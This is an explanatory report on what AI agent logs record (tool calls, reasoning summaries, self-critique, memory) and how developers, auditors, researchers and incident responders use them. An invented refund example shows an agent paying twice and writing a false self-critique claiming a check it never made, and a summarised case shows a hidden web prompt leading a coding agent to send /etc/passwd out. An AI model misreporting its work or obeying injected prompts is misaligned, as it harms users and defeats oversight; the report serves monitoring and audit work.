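# Agent logs: records of reasoning, tool use, self-critique and memory, and who uses them

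## What an agent does and what its logs contain

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model picks an action, reads the result and picks the next one, until the task ends or the model needs an answer from a person. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that "directs its own processes and tool use" instead of following a fixed script. In the post's example, an agent filing an expense claim reads photographs of receipts and enters the amounts in the company's expense system. When the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly limit, the agent asks whether it may look up the expense policy before it tries again.

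An agent log is any stored record of what happened during an agent's run. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) counts as logs the prompts and messages sent to the model, the text and tool requests it produced, the tools' responses, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. Most of the useful evidence is in records of four things: tool use, the model's reasoning, its criticism of its own work, and what it keeps in memory. These records often appear together in one file and look alike, but some are stronger evidence than others. For example, a payment service's receipt is better evidence of a payment than the model's mention of it, because the receipt comes from the system that moved the money.

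### The loop, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop of Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own computer. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build agents, treats an explicit loop of this sort as common to all mature systems. The loop goes roughly as follows.

1. The harness assembles the input. The harness is the ordinary software around the model, which builds the model's input, carries out its tool calls and stores its memory. Codex puts together a list of items: standing instructions, a description of each tool, the permissions in force, the working folder and the user's request. If the agent has a memory, the harness can fetch stored notes at this point, and the record of a memory read arises here.

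2. The model reasons. A server turns the text into tokens, integers that stand for words and pieces of words. The model generates new tokens and the server turns them back into text. Many models first write a chain of thought, in which they work towards an answer or an action. The reasoning record is this text, or a summary of it.

3. The model proposes a tool call. Its output is either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request, for instance to run a command that prints a file. The request is still only text, and nothing outside the model has changed yet. The tool-use record starts with it: the name of the tool, the arguments and an identifier for the call.

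4. The harness executes the call, if the permissions allow it. Some harnesses stop here and wait for a person's approval.

5. The result comes back. The harness adds the tool's output to the input, under the identifier of the call, and sends the longer list to the model. This completes the tool-use record. One request from a user can set off hundreds of such rounds.

6. The agent updates its memory. Some agents write notes that outlast the run, such as a customer's preference or the circumstances of a failed call. Each writing, changing or deleting of a note gives rise to a memory record.

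Self-critique occurs when the harness prompts the model, or a second model acting as critic, to assess the work so far, so it has no fixed place in this cycle. It repeats the first two steps and again produces text. Unless the critic makes its own tool calls, it can judge only from its input. A reader cannot tell from the sentence "all tests pass" alone whether it is based on a test run.

Tool-use records are more reliable because ordinary code writes them as it carries out the call, but they cover little beyond the call itself. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, the ordered text of one run, from the outcome, the state the run leaves behind. A flight-booking agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation, and someone has to check the database to find out.

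None of the four kinds of record contains the network's internal activations, the arrays of numbers that the model computes at each layer between its input and the next token. As Bolin explains, a harness usually reaches the model through an interface that takes in text and returns text, so the software that keeps the log doesn't receive the activations. Measuring them requires access to the running model and different methods. The distinction matters most for reasoning records. A chain of thought is output that the model generates token by token, like the rest of the reply, but it is easy to mistake for a readout of the computation. How far it reflects what produced the action is an empirical question, which researchers discuss as faithfulness.

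A log's contents depend on what someone chose to capture. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging tools commonly keep inputs, outputs and timings, but less consistently record reasoning and the permissions under which an action took place. Their explanation is that software can often observe an operation directly, whereas a developer has to deliberately expose the reasoning or attach the permission to the action. A log can therefore contain thousands of entries without showing why the agent acted or what permission it had.

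### Provider, harness and deployer

Other gaps in the logs arise because different organisations run different parts of the system. The model provider runs the model, and the deployer runs an agent built on it. Either may operate the harness, and whichever does is best placed to keep the log.

With Codex CLI, the harness runs on the user's machine while the model runs on a server. In Bolin's sample entries, the harness receives a round of reasoning as a short summary and an encrypted block. It can store the block and send it back with the next request, but only the server can decrypt it. To keep a long run within the model's input limit, Codex replaces the earlier parts with a shorter list, which also includes an encrypted item. This step is called compaction. The deployer therefore has a detailed record of the commands its harness ran, but only a partial record of the reasoning behind them.

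With Anthropic's Managed Agents service, the customer defines the task, the tools and the limits, and Anthropic runs the agent and its harness. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, the service records every model call, tool call and result in an append-only log called the session. New entries go at the end of the log, and earlier ones stay as they were.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why the company began storing this log separately. In the first design, the log, the harness and the workspace for the agent's code shared one container (an isolated bundle of software and files), so the log was lost if the container failed. A harness bug, a lost network packet and a failed container all looked the same from outside. To tell them apart, an engineer had to open a shell inside the container, which often also held users' data. Now a crashed harness can restart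 and resume from the last event in the log.

The separation also means that the harness may trim or summarise what the model sees while the session keeps the original events. The log may therefore not show exactly what the model saw at a given step.

Guidance on who should record what follows the same division of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) would have agent developers build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, outcomes and reasoning, including the plans that the model rejected. Deployers would then configure the logging, protect it from tampering and watch it for signs of trouble. The EU's AI Act also ties the duty to control. As *Agentic process evidence* (2026) sets out, providers and deployers of the systems that the Act covers must each keep the logs under their own control, in general for at least six months, but the Act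 defines no format for an agent's session. (A "provider" in the Act is the supplier of the AI system, who need not be the company that runs the underlying model.)

### Four readers

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that one record rarely serves every audience without being adapted. A full transcript may expose sensitive data, and a summary may omit evidence that someone needs to challenge a decision. Developers, auditors, researchers and incident responders, for example, use the same file to answer different questions.

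To find out why an agent failed, developers need the exact sequence of steps, with arguments, error messages and the state of the environment. An early survey of monitoring tools, *A Taxonomy of AgentOps for Enabling Observability of Foundation Model based Agents* (Dong, Lu and Zhu, 2025), describes three levels at which a developer can look for the fault: the final response, a single step (such as the choice of a tool), and the whole path that led to the answer.

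An auditor asks whether the agent was allowed to do what it did, and whether anyone can show this. The relevant evidence is the permission, the version of the policy in force at the time and the name of whoever approved the action. Public documentation of such controls is thin. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found monitoring records clearly visible in 37 of them. The placement of checkpoints, where a person or a rule can stop an action, was clearly visible in 6, and the independence of whatever validates the work in 4. These figures measure only disclosure, since companies may have controls that they do not describe in public.

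Researchers want to know how often a behaviour occurs and under what conditions. They cannot learn this from a single run, because the same agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of succeeding three times in a row. Researchers therefore read transcripts in bulk, often with software that searches or classifies them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that the pass-or-fail scores of most agent tests conceal what matters for real use. The failures they collect from earlier log studies include agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

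An incident responder, who must stop, explain and repair harm, urgently needs to know what the agent affected and whether the harm is still going on. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to list what a report on an attacked agent should contain. The list includes the messages, the reasoning, the reads and writes of memory, and the identity under which the agent made each call. It also separates the tools the agent used from those it could have used but didn't. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that manipulated input may exist only briefly, before or during the run, and may be gone by the time anyone investigates.

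### An invented example: one refund, two payments

In this invented case, a shop has an agent that answers customers' messages. The shop is the deployer and operates the harness, another company provides the model, and a payment service moves the money. On 2 March the agent agrees to refund $80 on order 4471 and stores a note, m-31, that the shop owes this sum. On 3 March, in run 41, it pays the refund (payment R-118), but the run breaks off before the agent updates the note. On 9 March the customer writes again, and the harness starts run 58.

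| Time | Entry | Kind of record | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | e1 | Input | Customer's message: "Has my refund for order 4471 gone through?" |
| 10:02:12 | e2 | Memory read | Note m-31, dated 2 March: "Shop still owes $80 refund on order 4471" |
| 10:02:15 | e3 | Reasoning | "The shop still owes $80 on this order. I will pay it now." |
| 10:02:16 | e4 | Tool call c-7 | issue_refund: order 4471, $80.00 |
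| 10:02:18 | e5 | Tool result c-7 | Status: paid. Payment R-207 |
| 10:02:21 | e6 | Self-critique | "Refund is correct: checked against the account" |
| 10:02:22 | e7 | Memory write | Note m-31 now reads: "$80 refund on order 4471 paid 9 March" |
| 10:02:23 | e8 | Reply | "Your $80 refund is on its way." |

A person who reads only this run would find nothing obviously wrong. Entry e5 is good evidence that the payment service accepted an $80 refund at 10:02:18, but it doesn't show that this was the second refund. To learn that, the reader needs the log of run 41 or the payment service's own list, which includes both R-118 and R-207.

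The self-critique in e6 is false, and the log is enough to show this if it is complete. The run's only tool call, c-7, makes a payment and looks nothing up. If the harness had failed to record another call, the log could be missing a lookup.

The reasoning in e3 fits the obvious explanation that the stale note misled the model, but does not prove it. A model that pays whenever a customer mentions a refund might have written the same two sentences. Running the case again without the note would test this.

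In entry e7, the agent replaced the wrong note with one that is accurate but incomplete. A responder who opens the memory store on 10 March will find a refund paid on 9 March and no sign of the error. In run 58, the old wording survives only because the harness logged the read in e2.

Each kind of log helps each reader with a different question, in this case and in others:

| | Developer | Auditor | Researcher | Incident responder |
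|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Which call failed, or carried the wrong arguments? | Did the agent have permission to make this call? | How often do agents pay or delete without a lookup first? | Which accounts, files or payments did the agent change? |
| Reasoning | Which part of the input did the model refer to before it acted? | Did the model mention the rule that applied? | Under what conditions does the model write about taking a shortcut? | Did an outsider's instruction turn up in the model's plan? |
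| Self-critique | Did the agent notice the fault or approve it? | Does the run contain the review that the policy requires? | How often do agents approve work that later proves wrong? | Which other runs contain an approval with no check behind it? |
| Memory | Which stored note fed the wrong step? | Who or what wrote the note, and when? | How does behaviour change as notes accumulate? | Can the next run still read the false note? |

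## Tool-use logs and how a run is recorded

In the refund example, the tool call c-7 has two log entries, one for the call (e4) and one for the result (e5). The call went through five stages, and no single piece of software has access to all of them.

| Stage | In the refund example | Who can record it | Entry in run 58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The model writes a request: issue_refund, order 4471, $80.00 | Harness or model provider | Perhaps e4 |
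| Permission | A rule or a person allows the refund or refuses it | Harness or a separate policy service | None |
| Execution | The harness sends the request to the payment service | Harness | Perhaps e4 |
| Result | The payment service answers "paid, R-207" | Harness | e5 |
| Effect | $80 leaves the shop's account | Payment service | None; the service's own list has R-207 |

Entry e4 could record the call the model proposed or the request the payment service received, depending on whether the harness wrote it when reading the model's output or when sending the request. The two differ whenever a harness blocks a call or repairs its arguments, so a thorough log includes both.

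*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (November 2026), a study of how agents handle approvals, records the permission decision, the generated call, its dispatch and the resulting change of state as separate events. Some of its tests run the last steps of an automated office workflow twice, with all earlier steps held fixed. The protected action must take place in the run where the approver says yes, but not in the run where the approver says no. The study judges a refusal by whether the action happened, even if there is a message that the agent has refused or a note of the refusal in a database.

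*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a system that keeps a separate record of the permission stage. A small library wraps each tool and sends every call first to a policy service, which checks it against the organisation's rules and returns ALLOW, DENY or REQUIRE_APPROVAL (a person must agree first). The service then stores the call's input, the result of every rule, the policy version and an operation identifier that links the decision to the request. The version matters to an auditor because the shop may have changed its refund rules since 9 March.

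### What goes wrong when a log keeps one stage

Suppose the payment service moved the money at 10:02:18 but its answer got lost on the network. After half a minute the harness gives up and writes "timeout" as the result of c-7. A log that keeps only results would record the refund as failed. The agent reads the same result and may well try again, in which case the customer gets another $80. A log that keeps only calls would show two requests, but not whether one or both led to a payment. The payment service's list shows how many payments were made. The harness can prevent the second payment by sending the same operation identifier with both attempts, if the service checks for repeats.

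*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) similarly describes how an agent that retries, replans or resumes after a crash can carry out one approved action several times, even if the system issues a new single-use token for each attempt. Every token is valid, so each execution looks authorised on its own. To prevent this, the system that issued the approval had to keep a lasting count of how often the agent had used it. An auditor who finds one approval in the log therefore also has to count the executions.

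Truncation can remove important details from a log. Suppose the harness cuts the logged arguments after 100 characters to save space, and the refund call begins with a long explanation for the customer. The amount comes after the cut, so the log contains a refund of unknown size. The permission record may not help either, because a decision that reads "issue_refund: allowed" would cover both $80 and $8,000. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an audit of three agent frameworks that all controlled which tools an agent could reach, but none checked the values of the arguments in each call by default.

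Suppose the shop's policy requires a person to approve any refund above $50. The log for run 58 has no entry for an approval decision. A manager may have approved the refund in another system, which would make this a gap in the records. Or the harness may have paid the refund without requesting approval, or despite a refusal, and either would breach the policy. A log of executed calls looks the same in all three cases.

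*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what a full record needs. Besides the tool's inputs and outputs, the list includes the instruction the action was meant to serve, the scope and expiry of the permission, the rule that matched, the approval status, and the chain of delegation at the time of the call. It also includes links from each action to the data and earlier actions it depended on, which take the most resources to record and search. In the refund example, such a link would connect c-7 to note m-31.

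### Traces and spans

Developers mostly record these events as traces. A trace is the linked record of one run, and it consists of spans, each of which describes one timed operation. A span has a name, a start and an end, a status, and a set of named fields. It also has three identifiers: one for the trace, one for the span itself, and one for its parent, the operation within which it started. A viewer uses the parent identifiers to draw the run as a tree. Leaving out the memory operations, run 58 would look roughly like this:

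```
invoke_agent refund_agent          10:02:11 – 10:02:23
├── chat                           10:02:12 – 10:02:16
├── execute_tool issue_refund      10:02:16 – 10:02:18
├── chat                           10:02:18 – 10:02:22
└── chat                           10:02:22 – 10:02:23
```

Each "chat" span is one request to the model. The tree shows a developer the order and duration of the steps. Here, the model took four seconds to decide on the refund, and the payment service took two seconds to carry it out.

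The parent pointer doesn't always identify what caused a tool call. The refund's parent is the agent's run as a whole, so the tree doesn't show which of the model's replies contained the refund call. The order of events makes that obvious here, but when an agent issues several calls at once, or several similar ones in a row, a reader has to match the call identifier in the model's reply (c-7) with the one on the tool span.

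Traces also tend to stop at an organisation's boundary. If the harness sends the trace identifier with the refund request and the payment service stores it, a reader can later match payment R-207 to run 58. Otherwise the reader has to match them by order number, amount and time. Payments R-118 and R-207 have the same order number and amount, so the reader could tell them apart only by time.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

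The open-source project OpenTelemetry develops common formats and software for recording traces, measurements and log events. Its semantic conventions standardize the names of spans and fields, so one company's viewing software can read the output of another company's agent. Widely used coding agents already export this kind of data. According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, VS Code Copilot exports full traces, OpenAI's Codex exports log events and measurements, and Anthropic's Claude Code exports log events and measurements, with traces in beta.

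Two spans matter most for agents. An invoke_agent span covers one invocation of the agent, and an execute_tool span covers one execution of a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the first, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the second. Their main fields are these:

| Level | invoke_agent | execute_tool |
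|---|---|---|
| Required | Name of the operation, model provider | Name of the operation |
| Required under a condition | Error type after a failure; where available, the agent's name and version, the requested model and the conversation identifier | Error type after a failure |
| Recommended | Token counts, the model that answered, the reason it stopped | Tool name; where available, tool type, description and call identifier |
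| Opt-in | Standing instructions, messages to and from the model, tool definitions | Arguments, result |

The last row has the largest consequences, because software that follows the conventions should record instructions, inputs and outputs only if a user opts in. OpenTelemetry explains that this content is often sensitive and bulky, and that storing it can be expensive or raise regulatory problems. Tool definitions, which describe the available tools, are off by default because of their size.

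With the default settings, run 58 would leave a record that issue_refund ran for two seconds and ended without an error. The order number, the amount and the payment number would be missing. A refund of the wrong amount to the wrong customer would produce the same span. A developer could use the span to find a slow tool, but an investigator would get almost no information about the refund from it. The standard fields of the execute_tool span also don't include a permission decision, so a deployer who wants one in the trace has to add a custom field.

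OpenTelemetry describes three patterns for recording content. The default is to record none. The second puts it directly on the spans, which suits test environments, where volumes are manageable and privacy rules are less of an obstacle. For production systems with sensitive data or large volumes, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, with a reference on the span. The shop could then let its engineers see every trace but restrict customers' messages to its auditors.

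Editing and sampling affect how far a reader can trust the stored record. The code that uploads the content may edit it first, for instance to black out a card number. Under the conventions, the span should then hold the edited version, so the stored message may differ from what the model received. Many systems also keep only a sample of their traces, so a missing span there is no evidence that the call didn't happen.

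The conventions are still changing, and Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists the revisions. Version 1.37 replaced the field gen_ai.system with gen_ai.provider.name. It also reorganised the chat history, because recording every message as a separate event had produced too many events in long conversations and made them hard to search. In version 1.41, OpenTelemetry split the invoke_agent span into one form for remote agents and one for agents that run inside the calling program, and added an invoke_workflow span for several agents working together.

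OpenTelemetry has replaced the old pages with a notice, *Moved*, which points to a separate repository for generative AI. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post from the vendor TrueFoundry, Boyu Wang (2026) dates the move to June 2026. On 21 August the new repository still marked the conventions as "Development" and had no official release, though it had added operations for planning and memory.

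Readers of a log need to know which version of OpenTelemetry's field names it uses. OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing software to keep using the older names by default, so that updates don't break their users' tools. Two agents in one company may therefore record the same fact under different names, and a search for `gen_ai.provider.name` would miss every run from the agent using the older names, without any warning.

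### Recording from inside: AgentTrace

A convention specifies what a span should look like, but software still has to produce it. One approach is to put recording code inside the agent. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) presents a Python package that does this without changing the agent's own code. At start-up, the package replaces each of the agent's public methods (the functions that other code may call) with a wrapper that takes the same inputs. Every later call goes through the following steps.

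1. The wrapper creates a trace identifier and a span identifier, or continues the ones already in use.
2. It writes a start event with the agent's name, the method's name and a summary of the arguments, and it notes the time.
3. It runs the original method.
4. If the output contains a marked-off stretch of reasoning, the wrapper cuts it out and logs it as an event of its own.
5. It writes a complete event with the duration and a summary of the result, and hands the result back to the agent.
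6. If the method fails, the wrapper instead writes an error event with the duration and the error message, and passes the error on, so that the agent reacts as it would have done anyway.

The pair of events partly helps with the timeout problem. If no complete or error event follows a start event, the program died during the call, and a reader knows that the outcome is unknown. But if the payment service pays and its response is lost, the wrapper records an error, because it can detect only that the method failed.

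AgentTrace records three kinds of event. Operational events describe the agent's method calls. Cognitive events hold prompts, the model's replies, and any reasoning, plans or reflections that the package finds in them by searching for known markers. Contextual events describe traffic with other systems, such as web requests and database queries. The package records these using OpenTelemetry's existing software, which patches common Python libraries while the program runs. In run 58, the call to issue_refund would be operational, the sentence "The shop still owes $80 on this order" cognitive, and the web request to the payment service contextual. A shared trace identifier links the three.

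Several design choices make the log weaker evidence. The wrapper stores a summary of the arguments, and AlSayyad and colleagues give the number of arguments and the type of the result as examples of what it records. The number of arguments would not distinguish an $80 refund from an $8,000 one. Logging failures never stop the agent, which protects the shop's service but lets calls go through unrecorded. Step 4 also gives the agent a slightly different text from the one the model wrote, which could change the agent's behaviour if it would otherwise have included its reasoning in the next request.

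AlSayyad and colleagues say the overhead is minimal because a successful call usually causes two events and the package exports them in batches. They report no measurement of the overhead. The paper has no evaluation, so readers cannot tell how many calls the wrappers miss or how often the search for markers finds the reasoning. The paper is best read as a clear design for recording from inside.

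### Recording from outside: AgentSight

When an agent runs a shell command, a wrapper records the command but not what happens next. The command may start a script that downloads and starts another program, and the wrapper records none of this. That gap matters a great deal for coding agents. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses boundary capture, which records from outside the agent's software. It relies on two interfaces that the agent has to use, the network to reach its model and the operating system to do anything on its machine. Both also change far more slowly than agent frameworks do.

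AgentSight uses eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. One set of probes attaches to the agent's encryption library and copies prompts just before they are encrypted and the model's replies just after they are decrypted. A second set monitors the kernel for new processes, opened files and network connections. To limit the volume, a filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent's process and the processes it starts.

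The harder task is to join the two streams, since a kernel event such as "process 812 opened a file" carries no mention of a prompt. AgentSight uses three clues:

- descent, meaning that the agent's process started the process in question, directly or through others
- timing, meaning that the event followed a reply from the model within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds
- matching text, such as a file name or web address that occurs both in the reply and in the system event

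A second language model then reads the joined trace and assesses whether anything in it looks suspicious.

Descent is solid evidence that the agent's process tree was responsible for an action. Timing and matching text are rules of thumb for linking the action to a particular reply, and they can fail when several tasks run at once or when the agent schedules a command for later. Zheng and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that the clues together "definitively establish causal relationships".

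The AgentSight paper reports how much the tool slowed Claude Code on three tasks, each run three times with AgentSight and three times without. Analysing a code repository took 132.33 seconds instead of 127.98 (3.4% more), writing code took 23.64 instead of 22.54 (4.9%), and compiling a repository took 92.72 instead of 92.40 (0.4%). The average is 2.9%, which the paper gives as less than 3%, although two of the three tasks exceeded that. With only three runs per condition and no measure of spread, the results show little beyond the slowdown being small, because a model's response time can easily vary by a second between runs.

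In the first of the paper's three test cases, a coding agent had to download and build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt got the agent to read the machine's file of user accounts, /etc/passwd, and send it to an outside server, in a command that looked like part of the build. AgentSight captured 521 events, merged them into 37, and recorded the whole chain from the web page to the outgoing connection, whereas a wrapper would probably have recorded a successful build command. The second model rated the chain as a likely attack because the actions didn't fit the task.

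In the second case, a research agent called a search tool with wrong arguments, got an error and kept repeating the same call. The monitors flagged the unusual consumption, and the second model traced it to the tool error. In the third case, a team of six coding agents produced 3,153 events, counted after merging. The trace showed that some agents kept waiting for files that others had locked.

These demonstrations each cover a single scenario, and in two of them the researchers had set up a fault or an attack. The paper does not report how often such a system raises false alarms on ordinary work, which a company would need to know before letting it raise alerts.

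Boundary capture also misses some effects. AgentSight directly observes effects on the agent's machine, such as a program starting or a file changing. In the refund example, it would record the model's request and a connection to the payment service, but not the movement of money, which happens on someone else's computers. The outside record that counts for a refund is therefore the payment service's list. A gateway, a server through which a company routes its agents' traffic, has a similar limit. Boyu Wang points out that it records what passes through it but misses local tools and any call that goes around it.

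### What sixteen logging methods record

In their survey of 90 studies, Wang and colleagues use ten yes-or-no criteria to compare the sixteen that deal with producing logs. AgentTrace and AgentSight are among the sixteen.

Three criteria cover where a method records: the whole run, single calls to models and tools, or traffic between agents and other components. Five cover what it records: the context of the agents involved, inputs and results, measurements such as time and cost, reasoning, and permissions. The last two cover how it captures the data, from within the agent's software or by intercepting it at a boundary. A method gets credit for reasoning only if it records an explicit plan or rationale, so prompts and replies alone don't count. It gets credit for permissions only if the log contains the information that decides whether an action is allowed, so recording the agent's identity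 is not enough.

Logging methods cover single calls within one agent well, but exchanges between agents much less so. Even when both agents log an exchange, a reader also has to know that the two entries belong together and which agent acted for which. If the shop's agent had passed the refund on to a separate payments agent, they could both have kept faultless logs, and there might still be no record that the payments agent acted on the shop agent's request.

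The earlier finding that logs cover reasoning and permissions less consistently than inputs and results comes from this comparison of what methods record. Wang and colleagues add that if the original record lacks the reasoning, later analysis can only construct or infer it. Some tools use a second language model to write a plausible rationale for steps the agent has already taken. That rationale can suggest where to look, but it is the second model's guess and should be labelled as such in the file.

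Most methods record data from inside the agent's software, where the agent's context is available. A few intercept data at a boundary, which captures more of what happens outside the software but less of the context, so each event must then be matched to an agent and a step. Only two of the studies combine both approaches. One checks calls just before a security-sensitive action, and the other adds externally observed operations to a step-by-step record of the agent's aims, observations and changes of plan.

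Wang and colleagues excluded industrial documentation and papers that only introduce a tool without enough technical and empirical detail, so their findings describe research on logging. The records companies keep about their agents in practice may be more or less detailed.

### What the readers get from tool logs

Developers get more from tool logs, with less effort, than other users do. Tool names, durations and error types are recorded by default, and they are usually enough to find the step that failed or stalled. To learn why it failed, a developer generally needs the arguments too, so it makes sense to turn on content capture, which records them, during testing.

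Researchers can also do a lot with spans that have no content. For example, the names and order of the tool calls are enough to count how often an agent issues a refund without a lookup first. However, this count misses cases where the agent looks up one order and refunds another. Finding those requires the arguments passed to the tools.

An auditor's main task is to match records from different stages. Each execution needs a permission decision that has the same operation identifier and was made before the call, under the policy in force at the time. In run 58, the auditor would find an execution with no decision and would have to ask the shop where else it keeps approvals.

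An incident responder can use results as search keys. For example, entry e5 contains the payment number R-207, which the responder can look up in the service's own list of payments. It also helps to check that list against the agent logs. A payment that appears in the list but in no agent log points to a lost record, a person acting by hand, or an agent that nobody was logging.

All of these uses concern what the agent did. It is much harder to learn from a tool log, even a complete one, why the agent did it. Call c-7, like the reasoning in e3, is consistent with the stale note being the cause, but also with other causes. The inputs rule out some explanations, such as a hidden instruction in e1. But they show only what the model was given, and it may have ignored any part of that.

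Fuller methods of recording have the same limit, although some of their terms suggest otherwise. The "intent" field in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* contains the task that a person gave the agent. Zheng and colleagues' "intent stream" consists of the decrypted text of prompts and replies, and AgentTrace's "cognitive events" are also text that the model wrote. These records can show that a model stated a reason before it acted, but not whether that reason faithfully describes why it acted.

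## Records of the model's reasoning

The log of run 58 has one reasoning entry, e3: "The shop still owes $80 on this order. I will pay it now." It reads like the model's own explanation of the refund, but the model may not have written those words. Depending on the provider and the settings, a log may store any of four things as "reasoning":

- the raw chain of thought, exactly as the model generated it
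- a reasoning summary, a shorter account of the raw text, which a different model may have written
- an encrypted block, which holds the raw text in a form that only the provider can read
- inferred reasoning, which a person or a program works out afterwards from the agent's inputs and outputs

If the harness prompts the agent to reflect on its work in a separate step, the result is a self-critique record instead.

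### What each provider returns

A deployer that uses a hosted model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google normally gets a summary and an encrypted block at most.

*Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation on reasoning, states that no display setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can choose between a summary and an empty text field. On recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, the field is empty by default, so a deployer who keeps this default stores no readable reasoning. Each block of reasoning also has a "signature", which contains the full text, encrypted. When the harness returns a tool's result, it has to send these blocks back unchanged so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

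In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking for the model's reasoning in session logs on a local disk and finding a 600-character signature but no text. According to McCanna, customers need an enterprise agreement to get the full text.

OpenAI's rules are similar. Its guide *Reasoning models*, in a version written for GPT-5.5, explains that developers can't see the raw reasoning and get a summary only if they request one. A harness that keeps the conversation history itself can also request encrypted blocks like those in the Codex example. The response includes the number of reasoning tokens. In the guide's example, they make up 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens, so the deployer can't read most of what the model generated.

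Google's *Gemini thinking* describes "thought steps" for the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series. Each step contains an encrypted signature and may also contain a summary if the developer has enabled summaries. Labels in viewing tools can be misleading. Google Cloud's *Thinking* says users of Agent Studio, a web page for trying out models, can see the "full thinking process", but later describes the same display as a summary.

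Deployers can get the raw chain of thought by running an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide to serving the company's open-weight model, recommends returning this text unless the request excludes it, and removing it from the model's input once the model has given its final message. The harness should log the reasoning when it arrives, because later requests won't contain it.

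| Model | Raw chain of thought | Summary | Encrypted block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, recent models | No | On request | Yes |
| Claude 4 to 4.6 | No | By default | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | No | On request | On request |
| Gemini 2.5 and 3 | No | On request | Yes |
| gpt-oss, on the deployer's own servers | Yes | Not needed | Not needed |

These rules also change between model versions. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. A company that upgraded may therefore see shorter reasoning entries in its logs even if the new model reasons as much as the old one.

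The provider can therefore read more than the deployer, whose auditors and incident responders can read only what the deployer has. Anthropic's servers decrypt the signature whenever a harness sends it back, so the company could technically recover the reasoning text. An incident responder should keep the encrypted blocks and ask the provider about them, even though the deployer can't use them on its own.

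### Empty entries and summaries

An empty reasoning entry is weak evidence that the model didn't reason. The deployer may have left summaries off, or the provider may have withheld part of the text for safety reasons. Google warns that a Gemini thought step may also lack a summary because the request was simple or the thought consisted of images. Sometimes there is no obvious reason. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports one o3 response with twelve empty summaries. The token count is a better guide in such cases, since it covers the full reasoning.

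The main risk of a summary is that it omits what the investigator needs. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas and that a different model writes them, but it doesn't report how much they lose. Suppose the raw reasoning behind e3 included the sentence "This note is a week old, but I'll assume it's still right." A summary could reasonably leave that out, and the shop would never learn that the model had detected the problem. A reader also can't treat the wording of a summary as the original model's own, because "I will pay it now" may be the second model's paraphrase of something more hesitant.

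Some Claude models also write progress updates between tool calls, telling the person watching what the agent has found and what it will do next. When a developer requests summaries, these updates arrive in the same format as summarised reasoning, and Anthropic notes that the two are then indistinguishable. A log can therefore mix the model's reasoning with text it wrote for an audience.

Switching models mid-run creates another gap. Each Claude model can read the encrypted reasoning of only certain others, and the service drops any blocks that the new model can't read. For example, a switch from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 loses the earlier reasoning. The harness's log may still contain summaries of that reasoning, but the second model never received it, so a reader shouldn't assume that the second model's actions built on it.

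Several recent Claude models may refuse if a developer tries to avoid all this by asking them to explain their reasoning in the reply. Anthropic directs developers to the summaries instead. An explanation in the reply is also a poor substitute for the reasoning, as the experiments below show.

### Reasoning inferred afterwards

Some agents run on models that write no chain of thought. In *Watson*, Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues (2024) call these "fast-thinking" models and present a system that infers their reasoning after the run. Developers often still prefer such models when a quick response matters, according to the paper's abstract.

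The system relies on prompt attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output. A simple method is to remove one part, run the model again and compare the results. In the refund case, a developer could run the step before e4 twenty times with note m-31 in the input and twenty times without it. If the model nearly always pays the refund when the note is included and nearly always looks up the order when it isn't, the note caused the difference. This is better evidence of the note's influence than e3, because it doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. It also leaves the original run unchanged, whereas asking an agent to reason aloud can change what it does.

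However, attribution shows which part of the input mattered, but not what the model did with it. The model may have understood the note as a current debt, or the word "refund" next to an amount may have triggered a payment. A claim such as "the agent believed that the shop still owed the money" therefore goes beyond the result. To use attribution, the developer also needs the complete input and the same version of the model, and one or both may be gone by the time anyone investigates.

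### Testing faithfulness with hints

A model's chain of thought may not faithfully reflect what produced its output, but many researchers assume that it does. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought treat them as a way to interpret the model. The figure was 16 of 42 for papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 for papers on autonomous systems.

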